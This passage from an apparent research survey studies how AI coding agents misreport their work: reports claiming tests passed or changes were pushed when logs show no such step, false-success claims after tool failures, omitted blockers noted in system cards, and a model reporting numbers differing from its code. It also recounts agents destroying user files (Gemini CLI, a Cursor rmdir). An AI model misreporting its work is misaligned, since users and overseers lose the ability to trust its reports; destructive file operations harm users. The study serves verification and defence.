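The second question in the study is whether a report describes what the agent did or what it had said it would do. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measure this with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of steps that two lists share in the same order, with gaps allowed. They divide by the length of the report, R, so that a long log doesn't lower the score:

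```
C(R, X)  =  LCS(R, X) / |R|
repair   =  C(R, plan) − C(R, log)
```

Repair is positive when the report matches the plan better than it matches the log. In the example, both reported steps are in the plan in the same order, so C(R, plan) is 2/2. Only one of them, WRITE, is in the log, so C(R, log) is 1/2. Repair is therefore 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

A related measure, divergence, gives the share of the plan that the agent didn't carry out in order:

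```
divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) / |plan|
```

The agent in the example carried out two of three planned steps, so divergence is 1/3.

In the 2,327 sessions with a plan, a log and a final report, the reports didn't generally resemble the plan more than the log. The median repair was zero, and repair was positive in 38.7% of sessions. Repair rose by about 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in divergence between the plan and the log (rank correlation 0.55). Median repair was negative when agents followed their plans exactly, but most reports resembled the plan more than the log when agents departed furthest from their plans.

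Part of this trend follows from the definitions. If the agent carries out every planned step in order, the whole plan is contained in the log. Anything the report shares with the plan it must then also share with the log, so repair can't be above zero. More generally,

```
repair  ≤  divergence × |plan| / |R|
```

The example reaches this limit, since 1/3 × 3/2 = 0.5. Greater divergence leaves more room for positive repair, even if the reports are unrelated to the plans. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that adjusting for the lengths of all three lists barely changed the trend, but the adjustment doesn't remove the limit. Pairing each plan and log with a report from another session would show how strong the trend is when there is no real connection. Without that comparison, the drift towards the plan is plausible but its size is uncertain.

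The lists also contain only types of action, so a report that an agent edited `config.py` would look perfectly faithful even if the agent had edited `train.py`, as planned. Positive repair is therefore a reason to check the log, but it doesn't prove that the report is false.

### Claims with nothing behind them in the log

Individual claims give a clearer picture of what can go wrong. A person read these two next to their logs and judged both unsupported:

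| Claim in the self-report | What the log shows |
|---|---|
| "All tests pass." | Twelve actions that read files or ran commands. Every command was a text search over the test files, and none ran a test. |
| "Pushed changes to remote, synced with local." | File reads, three edits, then `git diff` and `git status`. There is no `git push`. |

In another session, the agent reported that it had committed a merge resolution, and the log contained the merge, the edits, the commit and a push. Someone who reads only the report would find all three claims equally plausible.

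An unsupported claim may still be true. The developer could have run the tests in another window, or an earlier session could have pushed the changes. But the log contains no test run from which the first agent could have learned that the tests passed. Claims about results make up about a third of all claims in the study. They are harder to check than claims about actions because the reader has to find the command that established the result, not just the edit meant to produce it.

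Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to count unsupported claims automatically. They used simple rules for claims that named a file or command, and Claude Haiku 4.5 for most of the rest. To test the model, they took 99 of the claims it had judged and had a person decide, without seeing its verdicts, whether any action in the log supported each one.

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
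| **Person: supported** | 29 | 7 |
| **Person: unsupported** | 37 | 26 |

The model and the person agreed on 55 claims. Given how many claims each accepted, they would have agreed on 45 by chance, so Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, is only 0.185. The model accepted 37 claims that the person rejected, and rejected only seven that the person accepted. It belongs to the same family as most of the agents in the collection, and Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich say this may have biased it toward that family's text. They report its overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims but draw no conclusions from it.

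The person's 63 out of 99 should not replace that figure. The sample leaves out the claims that the rules had settled, many of which name a file or command and are easy to confirm. It was also stratified by the model's verdict categories, so its mix of claims differs from the mix in ordinary reports. And the person had to choose between "supported" and "unsupported". In an earlier round that also offered "partial", 77% of the judgements were "partial". Many of the 63 are probably claims with some basis in the log, such as a correct statement that files had changed, accompanied by a number that nobody could check.

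### Fourteen agents in small test projects

Controlled tests can avoid using a model as judge. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) gives the agent a small project and a one-line instruction. The agent can do the job properly or take a shortcut that only makes the job look done, and Parikh uses a test that the agent can't see to tell which it chose. The paper tested fourteen configurations on six such scenarios, three times each. Three were products (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI), and the other eleven were models running in OpenCode.

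Parikh set each final message against the agent's command log and counted runs in which the agent did any of the following:

- claimed that the tests passed without having run any
- ran a destructive command and never mentioned it
- edited files and then said almost nothing

Gemini CLI did one of these in five of its 18 runs and Claude Code in two. Most configurations never did. The paper gives only the combined count, so the number of false claims about tests is unknown, though for Gemini CLI it is between zero and five.

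These low rates help balance the examples from real sessions, but they are rough. An agent that misreports 15% of the time still has about a one-in-twenty chance of completing 18 independent runs without misreporting. Three runs of the same scenario are probably not fully independent, so a clean record is even weaker evidence than that figure suggests. The scoring uses fixed lists of phrases, which makes it repeatable, but it could miss unusual wording. Short tasks in small projects also give an agent less to lose track of than a session with 59 actions.

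Agents rarely took the shortcut and then reported the job as done. Most configurations never did this in 12 runs, while Codex and Gemini CLI each did it twice. Agents differed more when the user insisted on something that the project's documentation contradicted. Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction in all six of its replies, and Claude Code did so in none of its six. Xu and Wu saw nearly the same split with outdated instruction files. The harness matters as well as the model. Gemini 3.5 Flash accepted the user's claim without comment in all six replies in OpenCode, but in only three in Gemini CLI.

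### Reporting after a tool has failed

An agent may wrongly claim that tests passed because it chose the wrong command, misread the result or reported it falsely. To study only the report, *Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gave models a user's request and the record of a tool call that had already failed. The models couldn't retry the call and could only write the message to the user.

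The benchmark has 100 invented tasks in five equal groups: a page the tool couldn't fetch, a missing attachment, a failed program or query, a refused permission, and outdated data. Each group has equal numbers of tasks with a neutral request and with four kinds of pressure from the user, who may expect a particular answer, be in a hurry, demand a choice between options, or want the model to hide the failure.

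Each model answered every task under three sets of instructions. The first asked only for an accurate and helpful response. The second also told the model not to claim anything it hadn't observed and to disclose the problem. The third, which Zhu and colleagues call an evidence contract, required four fields. For a coding agent whose test run had crashed, an answer might look like this:

```
STATUS:       I renamed the flag, but the change is untested.
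EVIDENCE:     pytest stopped with an import error before running any tests.
LIMITATION:   I don't know whether the existing tests still pass.
NEXT ACTION:  Install the missing package and run pytest again.
```

Six models each gave two answers per case, for a total of 3,600 responses, all graded by hand. A response counted as a false success if the model claimed without evidence that an action, check or task had succeeded.

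| False-success rate | Basic instructions | Told to be transparent | Four required fields |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 34.0% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0% | 5.5% | 2.0% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 15.5% | 6.5% | 0.5% |
| Ministral 8B 3.0 | 29.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5% | 20.5% | 2.0% |
| All six | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |

The share of responses with invented details, such as a value from a file the model never saw, fell in the same way, from 28.3% to 14.3% to 0.8%. Stronger models weren't more honest under the basic instructions. Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest rate, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small and much older model, had the lowest. But a plain instruction to be transparent greatly lowered Sonnet 5's rate, while Nemotron and Ministral needed the required fields.

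The 22.8% is a poor guide to how often an agent misreports a crash to an ordinary user, because the errors came from two kinds of pressure: the user demanding a choice and the user wanting the failure hidden. For the three models in the original experiment (Sonnet 5, Nemotron and GPT-5.6 Terra), the false-success rate under basic instructions was 85.0% when the user demanded a choice, and close to zero when the request was neutral, urgent or hinted at an expected answer. Their overall rate was 28.5% across five equal groups of tasks, so the rate when the user wanted the failure hidden was at most 57.5%, and probably close to that. Each kind of pressure was tested on different tasks, so the wording may not be the only reason for the difference.

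A forced choice also makes it harder to answer honestly. If a user insists on "pass" or "fail" after the test program has crashed, the model has to refuse the format to be accurate. The four fields let the model answer accurately without refusing, which may be much of why they worked. Zhu and colleagues changed the wording, the rules and the layout together, so they can't separate the effects of each.

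The tool fails in every benchmark task, which favours any instruction that makes a model cautious. The graders did check for usefulness, and the share of useful responses rose from 74.9% to 98.8% with the four fields. But a model that had learned to report every task as blocked could do well on this test and still be frustrating in daily use. Adding an equal number of tasks in which the tool succeeds would show whether models do this. The graders could also recognise the four-field answers by their layout, and Zhu and colleagues report no second round of grading to test consistency.

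The models in this test could see a failure, but in the pyflow runs, a command returned a success exit status even though it had run no tests. An agent that fills in the EVIDENCE field from the exit status alone would write a correctly formatted but false report.

### What users complain about

Users sometimes discover only later that an agent's report was false. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) paraphrase a complaint about an agent that reported updating 15 files but had left one of them unchanged. The researchers collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI agents and language models, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used GPT-5.1 to find and classify complaints about how agents had handled a task.

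The model found 6,623 such complaints in 4,367 posts. In 679 of them (10.3%) the agent had misreported its own actions, and in 213 (3.2%) it had misdescribed its environment, for instance by misstating what exists on the user's machine. A wrong file path in a report would count as misdescribing the environment. Two people checked a sample and found that 95% of the model's labels were right on average across the categories, but that it had missed about a third of the failures.

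These percentages are shares of complaints, not of sessions. People post about what annoys or alarms them, and they can only post about what they notice. Users can easily see that an agent has run for hours without progress, but they may never discover a false claim about tests. To test how well the posts reflect experience, Mittal and colleagues showed descriptions of failures to 73 regular users of agents. The number of these users who had experienced a type of failure was almost unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit (a rank correlation of 0.03). Only 14 to 17 people rated each type, so this comparison is rough too.

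The same users rated misreported actions as relatively serious and relatively hard to notice. They usually dealt with false accounts by checking the work by hand. After an agent went beyond its task, one participant made a habit of reading the changes before committing them instead of trusting the agent's summary.

### What the developers' own tests show

AI companies publish system cards that describe tests of their new models' abilities and safety. Several recent cards cover reports of completed work, and their findings are mixed.

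OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". In the card's summary, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI states that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Such omissions are harmful because they can mislead the user without a direct lie. If an agent couldn't start the test suite and reports only its edits, the user will probably assume that the edits work.

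Owen (2026), in *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you*, cites a headline from the news site The New Stack that Astra is twice as likely to hide coding failures, and points out that the headline doesn't name the model Astra was compared with. The starting rate matters just as much, because a rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 30% to 60% both double the risk but call for very different amounts of checking.

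Anthropic's results look better on the whole. Digital Applied (2026), a company blog, cites Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as reporting that 4.6% of code summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. In September, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely than previous models to claim falsely that it had completed a task.

A model can pass a test of whether it describes its code honestly and still guess at a flag in daily work without looking it up. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises another part of the June card, in which Anthropic reviewed 886 sessions from its internal use of Mythos 5. The problems it found included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and stating guesses as facts.

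*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an outside test of Claude Fable 5.2, which came out in November. The test found errors much like the wrong learning rate in the README. The model worked on tasks that offered a tempting way to cheat, and it cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. The automatic graders marked some runs as cheating that looked honest from the model's own account. At first peralice suspected a fault in the graders, but the code showed that Fable 5.2 had reported numbers slightly different from those in its code. The differences were small enough to get past a reader with no reason to doubt the report, but they changed what the solution did. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

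### Commands and parameters in agent-run research

The user of a coding agent can usually open the log. Someone who reads a paper about an agent's experiments can do so only if the researchers publish it. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined what was publicly available for 24 systems that carry out parts of research by themselves, mostly in machine learning:

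| Released or disclosed | Systems, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Code | 20 (83%) |
| Prompts | 17 (71%) |
| How the researchers selected the reported result | 16 (67%) |
| Seeds or execution traces | 9 (38%) |

A seed is the number that starts a program's random number generator. Training runs with the same seed, code, data and software will often give the same result, though some hardware adds small differences. An execution trace is a published record of what the system ran, much like a harness's log. Seeds and traces serve different purposes, and counting them together hides which of the two was released. The survey's table lists released seeds but no traces for the system ResearchAgent, and traces but no seeds for AI Scientist-v2.

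Suppose an agent's paper about the run in `runs/a7` reports an accuracy of 81% and gives the learning rate as 1e-4, when the command used 3e-4. A reader with only the code can confirm that `train.py` accepts `--lr` and run it with 1e-4. If the result is 79%, the reader can't tell whether the paper has the wrong learning rate, the original run had a lucky seed, a library has changed, or the agent reported the best of ten attempts.

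If the reader repeats the run at 1e-4 with several seeds and the results all fall between 78.5% and 79.5%, luck is unlikely to explain the published 81%. The reader could then try other learning rates until one gives 81%, but that might take dozens of runs and would show only that 3e-4 could have produced the result. With the original seed, a single run at 3e-4 that matched the published figure to several decimal places would be much stronger evidence. With the trace, the reader could find the learning rate in seconds by searching for the call to `train.py`.

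A trace also shows attempts that were left out of the paper. Sixteen of the systems disclosed how they selected a result, but readers can't confirm this without the record of the other runs.

The count of nine is small but fairly dependable. Excluding the two systems from before the era of language models still leaves a low count, nine of 22. One person did most of the classification, and a second, working only from the papers' abstracts, agreed on what had been released for nine of ten sampled systems. Ding and colleagues didn't try to run any of the released code, so readers may be able to reproduce the results of even fewer systems.

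## Checking a command before it runs: a verifier for programs, syntax and flags

Comparing an agent's report with the log reveals a wrong command only after the agent has run it. Some errors are visible in the command's text, so a harness can check for them before running it. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) tested a small program that does this without calling a language model. The program sits between the agent and the shell, which reads typed commands and runs them.

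### Three checks

The verifier takes each command through three steps:

1. It parses the command with `bash -n`. Bash is the usual shell on Linux, and `-n` makes it read a command without running it.
2. It looks for the program with `which`, which searches the folders where the system keeps its programs.
3. It compares each flag with a list for that program, extracted from the output of `--help` and `-h` and from the manual page.

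These invented attempts to save work in Git each fail at a different step:

| Command | Problem |
|---|---|
| `git commit -m "Rename the flag` | The quotation mark never closes. |
| `gti commit -m "Rename the flag"` | There is no program called `gti`. |
| `git commit --comment "Rename the flag"` | `git commit` has no `--comment` flag. |

The verifier keeps separate flag lists for subcommands, so a flag that works only with `git push` doesn't count as valid for `git commit`. It couldn't extract any flags for 8.9% of the tools in the study. In those cases, it lets the command through without checking the flags.

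When the lists were already saved, the median check took 2.55 milliseconds. Building a list the first time took up to about three seconds for most tools. Both take little time compared with a training run, and neither uses any tokens.

### What the verifier caught

The valid commands came from tldr, a collection of short, human-written examples for command-line tools. Althoubi used 1,986 of them, covering 482 tools on one Linux machine. Althoubi then altered commands to produce 1,986 examples of each of four errors: a missing program, broken syntax, an invented long flag such as `--comment`, and an invented short flag such as `-k`. The full set has 9,930 commands.

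| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 25.5% | 0% |
| Syntax and programs | 50.0% | 0% |
| Syntax, programs and long flags | 73.5% | 2.3% |
| Syntax, programs and all flags | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| The same, but skipping ambiguous flags ("selective") | 95.8% | 7.0% |

With all checks on, the verifier caught every missing program, every syntax error and 91.6% of the invented flags of each kind. It also raised 198 false alarms, all of them, according to Althoubi, on real flags that the extraction had missed.

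The selective version skips anything with one dash followed by several characters, because its meaning depends on the program. In `grep -rn`, the letters stand for two flags, `-r` and `-n`, but in `find -name` they spell a single flag. Such cases caused 59 of the 198 false alarms. Skipping them leaves 139 false alarms, or 7.0% of the valid commands.

### Warnings at a realistic error rate

Four out of five commands in this benchmark are invalid, so nearly all the alarms are correct, but a working agent makes far fewer mistakes. Althoubi also checked 42 commands written by a Claude model, and all were valid. A model with a 5% error rate would still produce 42 valid commands in a row about 12% of the time, so 5% is a reasonable rate to try.

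Suppose an agent writes 1,000 commands, of which 50 are invalid, with the four kinds of error equally common. The selective version then gives:

```
errors caught    =  0.958 × 50   ≈  48
false alarms     =  0.070 × 950  ≈  67
correct alarms   =  48 / (48 + 67)  ≈  42%
```

More than half of the alarms are wrong, although the verifier hasn't changed. If 6.8% of the agent's commands were wrong, half of the alarms would be right. At 30%, which might apply to an agent using obscure tools, about 85% of the alarms would be right, unless the help text for those tools is also harder to parse.

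For this reason, Althoubi proposes blocking a command only for broken syntax or a missing program, and warning the agent when a flag looks wrong. In the example, the harness would block about 25 invalid commands and no valid ones. If it also blocked suspicious flags, it would stop 67 valid commands, and the agent might replace a correct flag to get past the block. A warning could also lead the agent to replace a correct flag, though the agent is free to ignore it. Althoubi measured only detection, so we don't know how agents respond to these warnings.

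Blocking is less useful than the 50% figure suggests, because the shell would report most of these errors anyway. The main advantage is timing. Consider this command:

```
python train.py --lr 3e-4 --out runs/a7 && send-results runs/a7
```

With `&&`, the shell starts the second program only after the first has succeeded. If `send-results` doesn't exist, the shell won't report that until training ends, perhaps six hours later, but the verifier can report it before training starts.

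Althoubi's verifier can wrongly block a command in several cases that the paper lists as limitations, although the paper describes a wrong block as "impossible". `bash -n` rejects incomplete fragments. `which` misses aliases, shell functions and programs that became available during the session, for instance after the agent activated a Python environment. The paper recommends that a deployed verifier abstain in these cases.

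### How independent is the test?

The paper calls its benchmark "anti-circular" on the grounds that independent tests determined which commands were invalid. Those tests were `which` for missing programs, `bash -n` for syntax, and absence from the extracted list for flags. The verifier uses the same three tests, so catching 100% of missing programs and syntax errors mainly shows that the software works as designed.

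The program check's lack of false alarms is also partly due to how the examples were selected. Althoubi kept a tldr example only if `which` could find every program in it, a rule that removed 15 of 2,160 candidates.

The result for flags is more informative, but it mostly measures how often the verifier could extract flags from a tool's help text. The verifier had a list of flags for 91.1% of tools and caught 91.6% of invented flags. It abstains when it has no list, and otherwise it almost can't miss an invented flag, because such a flag is by definition not on the list.

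A better test would run each altered command in a safe environment and see whether the program rejected it. A flag can work without being on the list because many programs accept shortened forms. For example, `git commit` lists `--message` but also accepts `--mess`, since none of its other flags start that way.

The selective version's improvement also depends on how the test was built. It gave fewer false alarms without missing more errors because none of the invented flags had a single dash followed by several characters. Models do make errors of this kind. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of command writing, reports that a model used `-list-formats` where the program expected `-list formats`. The selective version would have missed this error.

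The false-alarm rate is the most trustworthy result for flags, because people wrote the valid examples without the verifier in mind. But it comes from one machine and from commands chosen to show typical use.

Nobody has measured how many of an agent's own errors the verifier would catch. It can catch a plausible invented flag as easily as a random one, since both are missing from the list. The share of errors it catches would depend more on how many are invented flags rather than wrong values, paths or tools.

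### What help text leaves out

A verifier that checks flags against Claude Code's help text can raise a false alarm. Anthropic's *CLI reference* warns that `claude --help` doesn't list every flag, so a missing flag may still be available. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, counted 67 long flags in the help text of version 2.1.322, and three more that appear only in the descriptions of other flags.

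Neither group includes `--channels`, which lets outside services send messages into a running session, or `--dangerously-load-development-channels`, which developers use to test such a service. Soldani reports that both flags work but are missing from the help text while the feature is in preview. A verifier relying on that text would wrongly warn about both.

Using the fuller web page instead would create the opposite error. Anthropic still lists `--enable-auto-mode` in the page's table of flags, with a note that version 2.1.111 removed it. A program that read only the first column would treat that flag as valid.

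A saved list also goes out of date. By Soldani's count, the number of long flags in Claude Code's help text rose from 62 to 67 between August and November 2026. Althoubi's verifier builds each list once, so whenever a tool is updated, a harness would have to rebuild that tool's list.

Project scripts are harder to check. In `python train.py --lr 3e-4`, the program is `python`, but `--lr` belongs to the script. A verifier that checked the script's flags against Python's own would warn about the correct `--lr` as well as the incorrect `--learning-rate`. Althoubi gives no rule for this. The harness could run `python train.py --help`, but a script that ignores its arguments would start training.

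### How often recent models get flags right

Li and colleagues give the most detailed recent figures on flag accuracy. Their benchmark covers 1,642 tools from Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security work. Each question is a request in plain English, and the model has to write the command. The main test has 5,000 questions, none of which name the tool.

| | Right program | Flags | Other arguments | Whole command exact |
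|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 87.4% | 71.5% | 61.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 86.0% | 68.6% | 59.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 82.4% | 63.5% | 55.8% |

The middle columns are F1 scores. "Other arguments" are strings with no flag in front of them, such as file names. The flag score covers only flag names, so a correct flag with the wrong value doesn't lower that score, but the whole command still counts as inexact.

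These percentages cover only the questions each system answered. Opus 5 left 26.5% of the questions unanswered, probably in large part because of safety restrictions on security topics, while GPT-5.6 Sol left almost none, so the rows don't compare the systems on the same questions.

Li and colleagues compare each answer with a single reference command, but another tool could often do the same job, so a command that doesn't match may still work. Many of the tools are also obscure, so an agent that mostly uses `git` and `pytest` should do much better. Still, the figures suggest that choosing the program is now easier for these models than completing the command.

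When 24 configurations of open models were given documentation for 20 candidate tools as well as the tools' names, their average share of exact commands rose from 28.3% to 73.1%. With the names alone, they had already chosen the right program about 95% of the time. Documentation helped much less in the password-policy study described earlier, but the prompt there contained only a link to it.

A model that has read the manual can write the right flag on its first attempt, whereas a list of valid flags can be used only to detect that something is wrong. The harness could combine the two by adding the relevant help text to its warning. Althoubi's verifier returns the suspicious flag, and nobody has compared this kind of warning with one that includes help text.

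Documentation doesn't prevent every error either. To build the benchmark, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-Max write 27,700 commands from the official documentation. More than half of those they inspected by hand contained invented or misspelled flags, such as `--silent` for `--silence`. They had a language model check the commands against the documentation, then used an isolated copy of Kali Linux to run the ones that passed. A further 11.95% failed because of a nonexistent tool or an invalid argument.

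About one command in eight therefore passed a documentation check and still didn't work. This figure isn't an estimate of Althoubi's miss rate, because a language model can miss a misspelling that a program would catch. Documentation can also be wrong or ambiguous. The `regtree` manual lists `-V` twice, once for hiding values and once for showing the version.

### Commands that pass every check

Running a command also misses some faults. After the sandbox runs, Li and colleagues reviewed questions that even their strongest model got wrong and found that another 4.9% of the reference commands were faulty. Some of these would pass all three of Althoubi's checks. The table shows two of them beside commands from earlier examples.

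| Command | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| `git --work-tree=/home/user/project status` | The user wanted Git to run in that folder, which is what `-C` does. |
| `dos2unix -n unix3.txt mac.txt` | The input and output files are in the wrong order. |
| `python train.py --lr 1e-4 --out runs/a7` | The learning rate should be 3e-4. |
| `pytest tests/ifds` | The folder has moved. |

The flag in the Git command is real but does the wrong thing. `--work-tree` changes where Git looks for the project's files, but Git still finds the project's history from the current folder. If the agent runs the command from a different project's folder, Git compares one project's files with another's history. It can then report a long list of changes that nobody made and return an exit status of zero.

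`dos2unix` converts the line endings of a text file. With `-n`, it reads the first file and writes to the second. If both files exist and the command lists them in the wrong order, it overwrites the file the user wanted to convert.

A valid flag can also have an invalid value. According to Soldani, `claude --effort auto` makes Claude Code print a warning and start the session at the default effort level. An agent that discards error messages, as Haiku often did in the pyflow runs, might never find out that the program ignored the value.

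Althoubi states that the verifier checks only whether a command can run as written, not whether it is the right command. Althoubi suggests also checking that a path exists before using it, much as Mehtiyev and colleagues proposed for instruction files. For commands, this would require knowing which arguments are inputs, because the folder in `--out runs/a7` isn't supposed to exist before the first run.

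The paper's opening example describes an agent that runs `tar -xf archive.tgz` to unpack a compressed file and gets an error because it left out the `z` flag for decompression. On Linux, `tar` is usually the GNU version, which doesn't need the flag. According to GNU's *Using Less Space through Compression*, `tar` recognises the compression format automatically when it reads an archive, unless the archive comes through a pipe or from some tape drives. In those cases, `tar` stops and displays the flag to add.

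Version 1.15 of `tar` introduced this change in December 2004, according to release notes quoted in the forum thread *options with tar j z are optional*. Even on an older system where the command fails, the verifier wouldn't catch the mistake, because `tar`, `-x` and `-f` all exist. The verifier checks for flags that shouldn't be there and can't detect a missing one.

### Edits by line number

Commands with invented flags usually fail with an error. Edits to files can go wrong more quietly, depending on how the agent tells the harness where to make the change. Suppose an agent reads these lines in `train.py`:

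```
40  parser = argparse.ArgumentParser()
41  parser.add_argument("--lr", type=float)
42  parser.add_argument("--out")
```

It decides to rename the flag by replacing line 41. Before the edit arrives, someone adds an import at the top of the file, which moves everything down by one line. The harness replaces the line that is now number 41:

```
41  parser.add_argument("--learning-rate", type=float)
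42  parser.add_argument("--lr", type=float)
43  parser.add_argument("--out")
```

The edit deleted the line that creates the parser and left the old flag in place. The harness reports success because it found line 41 and replaced it. The error appears only when somebody runs the script.

An edit can instead quote the text it should replace. The harness then searches for `parser.add_argument("--lr", type=float)` and finds it on line 42. If someone has since rewritten that line, the search finds nothing and the edit fails with an error, so the agent can read the file again.

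Althoubi tested these methods with 640 edits to 224 Python files. Each edit had a correct final file, defined in advance. The test moved lines or changed the indentation before applying the edit, then compared the result with the correct file.

| How the edit identifies its place | Correct after the file changed | Wrong result with no error |
|---|---|---|
| Exact quotation | 17.6% | 0% |
| Quotation, ignoring differences in spacing | 57.1% | 0% |
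| Closest match to the quotation | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Unified diff (the change with surrounding lines) | 37.5–53.6% | 0% |
| Line numbers | 0% | 99.1% |

Exact quotations often failed because a change in indentation was enough to stop them matching, but these failures produced an error. All five methods worked every time in files that hadn't changed. Edits that named a whole function to replace did worse. Even in unchanged files, they replaced the wrong function 12.7% of the time because several functions had the same name.

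The 99.1% follows almost directly from the design, because a remembered line number is nearly always wrong when every line has moved by one. The figure doesn't measure how often files change between reading and editing, which would determine the number of errors in practice. An agent can cause the shift itself by adding an import, and it will make the same mistake if it then uses line numbers from before that edit.

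Models also have trouble writing correct line numbers. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) tested edits located only by line number and found them far less accurate than rewriting the whole file, even when the code in the prompt was numbered.

### When a quotation matches twice

A quotation is safe only if the harness rejects it when it matches more than one place. When Althoubi let the harness accept the first match, it matched exact quotations to the wrong place in 2.0% of trials and reported no error. The problem can be more common in repetitive text. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) tested search-and-replace on 97 edits to prose and code and found 11 wrong results. In all 11, the quoted text occurred more than once and the software had changed the first occurrence.

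Harnesses differ in how strictly they match quoted text. *Harness Engineering: Anatomy, Architecture, and Evolution of Coding Agents* (2026), a study of source code, found that OpenHands requires an exact quotation that occurs only once. Mistral Vibe, which dropped approximate matching between April and July, now has the same rule. For most models, OpenCode tries nine increasingly flexible matches in turn.

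Althoubi proposes a compromise. The software first looks for a single exact match, then for one that differs only in spacing. If it finds neither, it accepts an approximate match only if the similarity is at least 0.90 and exceeds the runner-up's by at least 0.20. Otherwise it returns an error. In 8,320 trials, this method made one wrong edit without reporting an error. But it correctly applied only 51% of single edits after the file had changed, compared with 98% for the more permissive method, so the agent would have to reread the file and try again much more often.

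That is a small disadvantage when nothing else would catch a wrong edit. Althoubi considers the permissive method reasonable for single edits if the project has good tests. With that method, 2.3% of single edits went wrong silently. The rate rose to 39.3% for edits that changed two places at once, where the quotations were shorter.

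## Checking the result after a command runs: lost files in Gemini CLI and required test runs

A verifier can confirm that a `mkdir` command is well formed, but not that the folder exists after it runs. In July 2025, Gemini CLI moved a user's files to a folder it had supposedly just created. The folder apparently didn't exist, and the user reported that his files were gone.

### The Gemini CLI incident

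Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security company Cyware, was trying out coding agents on a Windows computer. He published an account under the title *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, and commenters quoted parts of it in the Hacker News discussion that followed. Gupta had asked the agent to rename the test folder it was working in and move the contents to `anuraag_xyz project`. From the quoted parts, the session went roughly like this:

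1. The agent found that it couldn't rename the folder it was working in.
2. It ran `mkdir` to create `..\anuraag_xyz project` (`..` means one level up) and treated the command as successful.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, where `*` stands for every file in the working folder.
4. It noticed that the subfolders were still there and tried to move them individually.
5. It couldn't find the files afterwards and told Gupta that it had lost his data.

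Mashable contacted Gupta for its article *Google Gemini deletes user's code* (2025) through a matching social media profile, and he confirmed that the account was his. Google had not responded to Mashable by publication, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. The AI Incident Database lists the case with a single news report and describes Google's role as "alleged". The evidence for the loss is therefore Gupta's statements and the text of his session.

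The evidence for the cause is weaker. Gupta wrote that he had "almost zero knowledge" of the Windows command line and had used AI to help with the analysis. Gemini's explanation, a guess generated afterward, was that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently". One commenter suspected that Gemini CLI's restrictions had blocked it from creating a folder outside the project, but nobody in the discussion could confirm this.

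### What `move` does when the folder is missing

Gupta's theory is that Windows renamed each file to `anuraag_xyz project`, so each one overwrote the one before and only the last survived. Windows does rename a file in this way if the command moves only one:

```
move notes.txt ..\backup
```

On Windows, `move notes.txt backup` puts `notes.txt` into `backup` if `backup` is a folder. If nothing has that name, the command renames the file to `backup`, as tldr's *move* explains. The command succeeds in both cases, so an exit status of zero doesn't show whether the file was moved or renamed.

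However, the theory fits Gupta's case badly, because the agent moved several files at once. In Command Prompt, the older Windows shell, `move` accepts a new file name only when it moves a single file, according to its help text (reproduced on CodeProject). One commenter reported that with several files the command stops with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file", but another reported that Windows creates the missing folder. In PowerShell, the newer shell, `move` is another name for `Move-Item`. According to Microsoft's *Move-Item*, that command gives the first file the missing folder's name, then displays an error and leaves the other files where they were.

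None of these outcomes would destroy every file but the last. That would take a separate move for each file, and Microsoft says Command Prompt asks before overwriting unless the command comes from a batch script. Gemini CLI may have used such a script, as one commenter suggested, but it isn't even clear which shell it used. If Gupta's theory were right, one file named `anuraag_xyz project` should also have remained, but another commenter pointed out that the session's output doesn't show one. Gupta may well have lost his files, but the published evidence doesn't explain how.

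### One listing before the move

If the folder was missing, a single command between steps 2 and 3 would have shown it:

```
dir "..\anuraag_xyz project"
```

`dir` lists a folder's contents, or returns an error if the folder doesn't exist. An agent that got the error could have stopped before moving any files. It could also have ended the destination path with a backslash, which marks it as a folder. When a commenter tried this with a missing folder, Windows reported an error and moved nothing.

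A listing wouldn't have helped if the folder existed and the files disappeared for some other reason. Copying the files, comparing the two folders and only then deleting the originals would have been safer whatever the cause.

In this session, the agent said its security restrictions prevented it from searching outside the project folder. The harness had apparently let it move files to a place it couldn't search. An agent in that position should ask the user to check the destination before it moves anything.

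Checking that a move worked doesn't make the next command safe. In *Agent's mis-quoted rmdir command recursively deleted my entire C:\ drive*, an unconfirmed report on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user describes an agent that successfully moved a project to another drive and then tried to delete the empty original folder. Errors with nested quotation marks made the command delete everything it could reach on the main drive, a loss the user put at about 200 gigabytes.

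### How a pipe hides a failed test run

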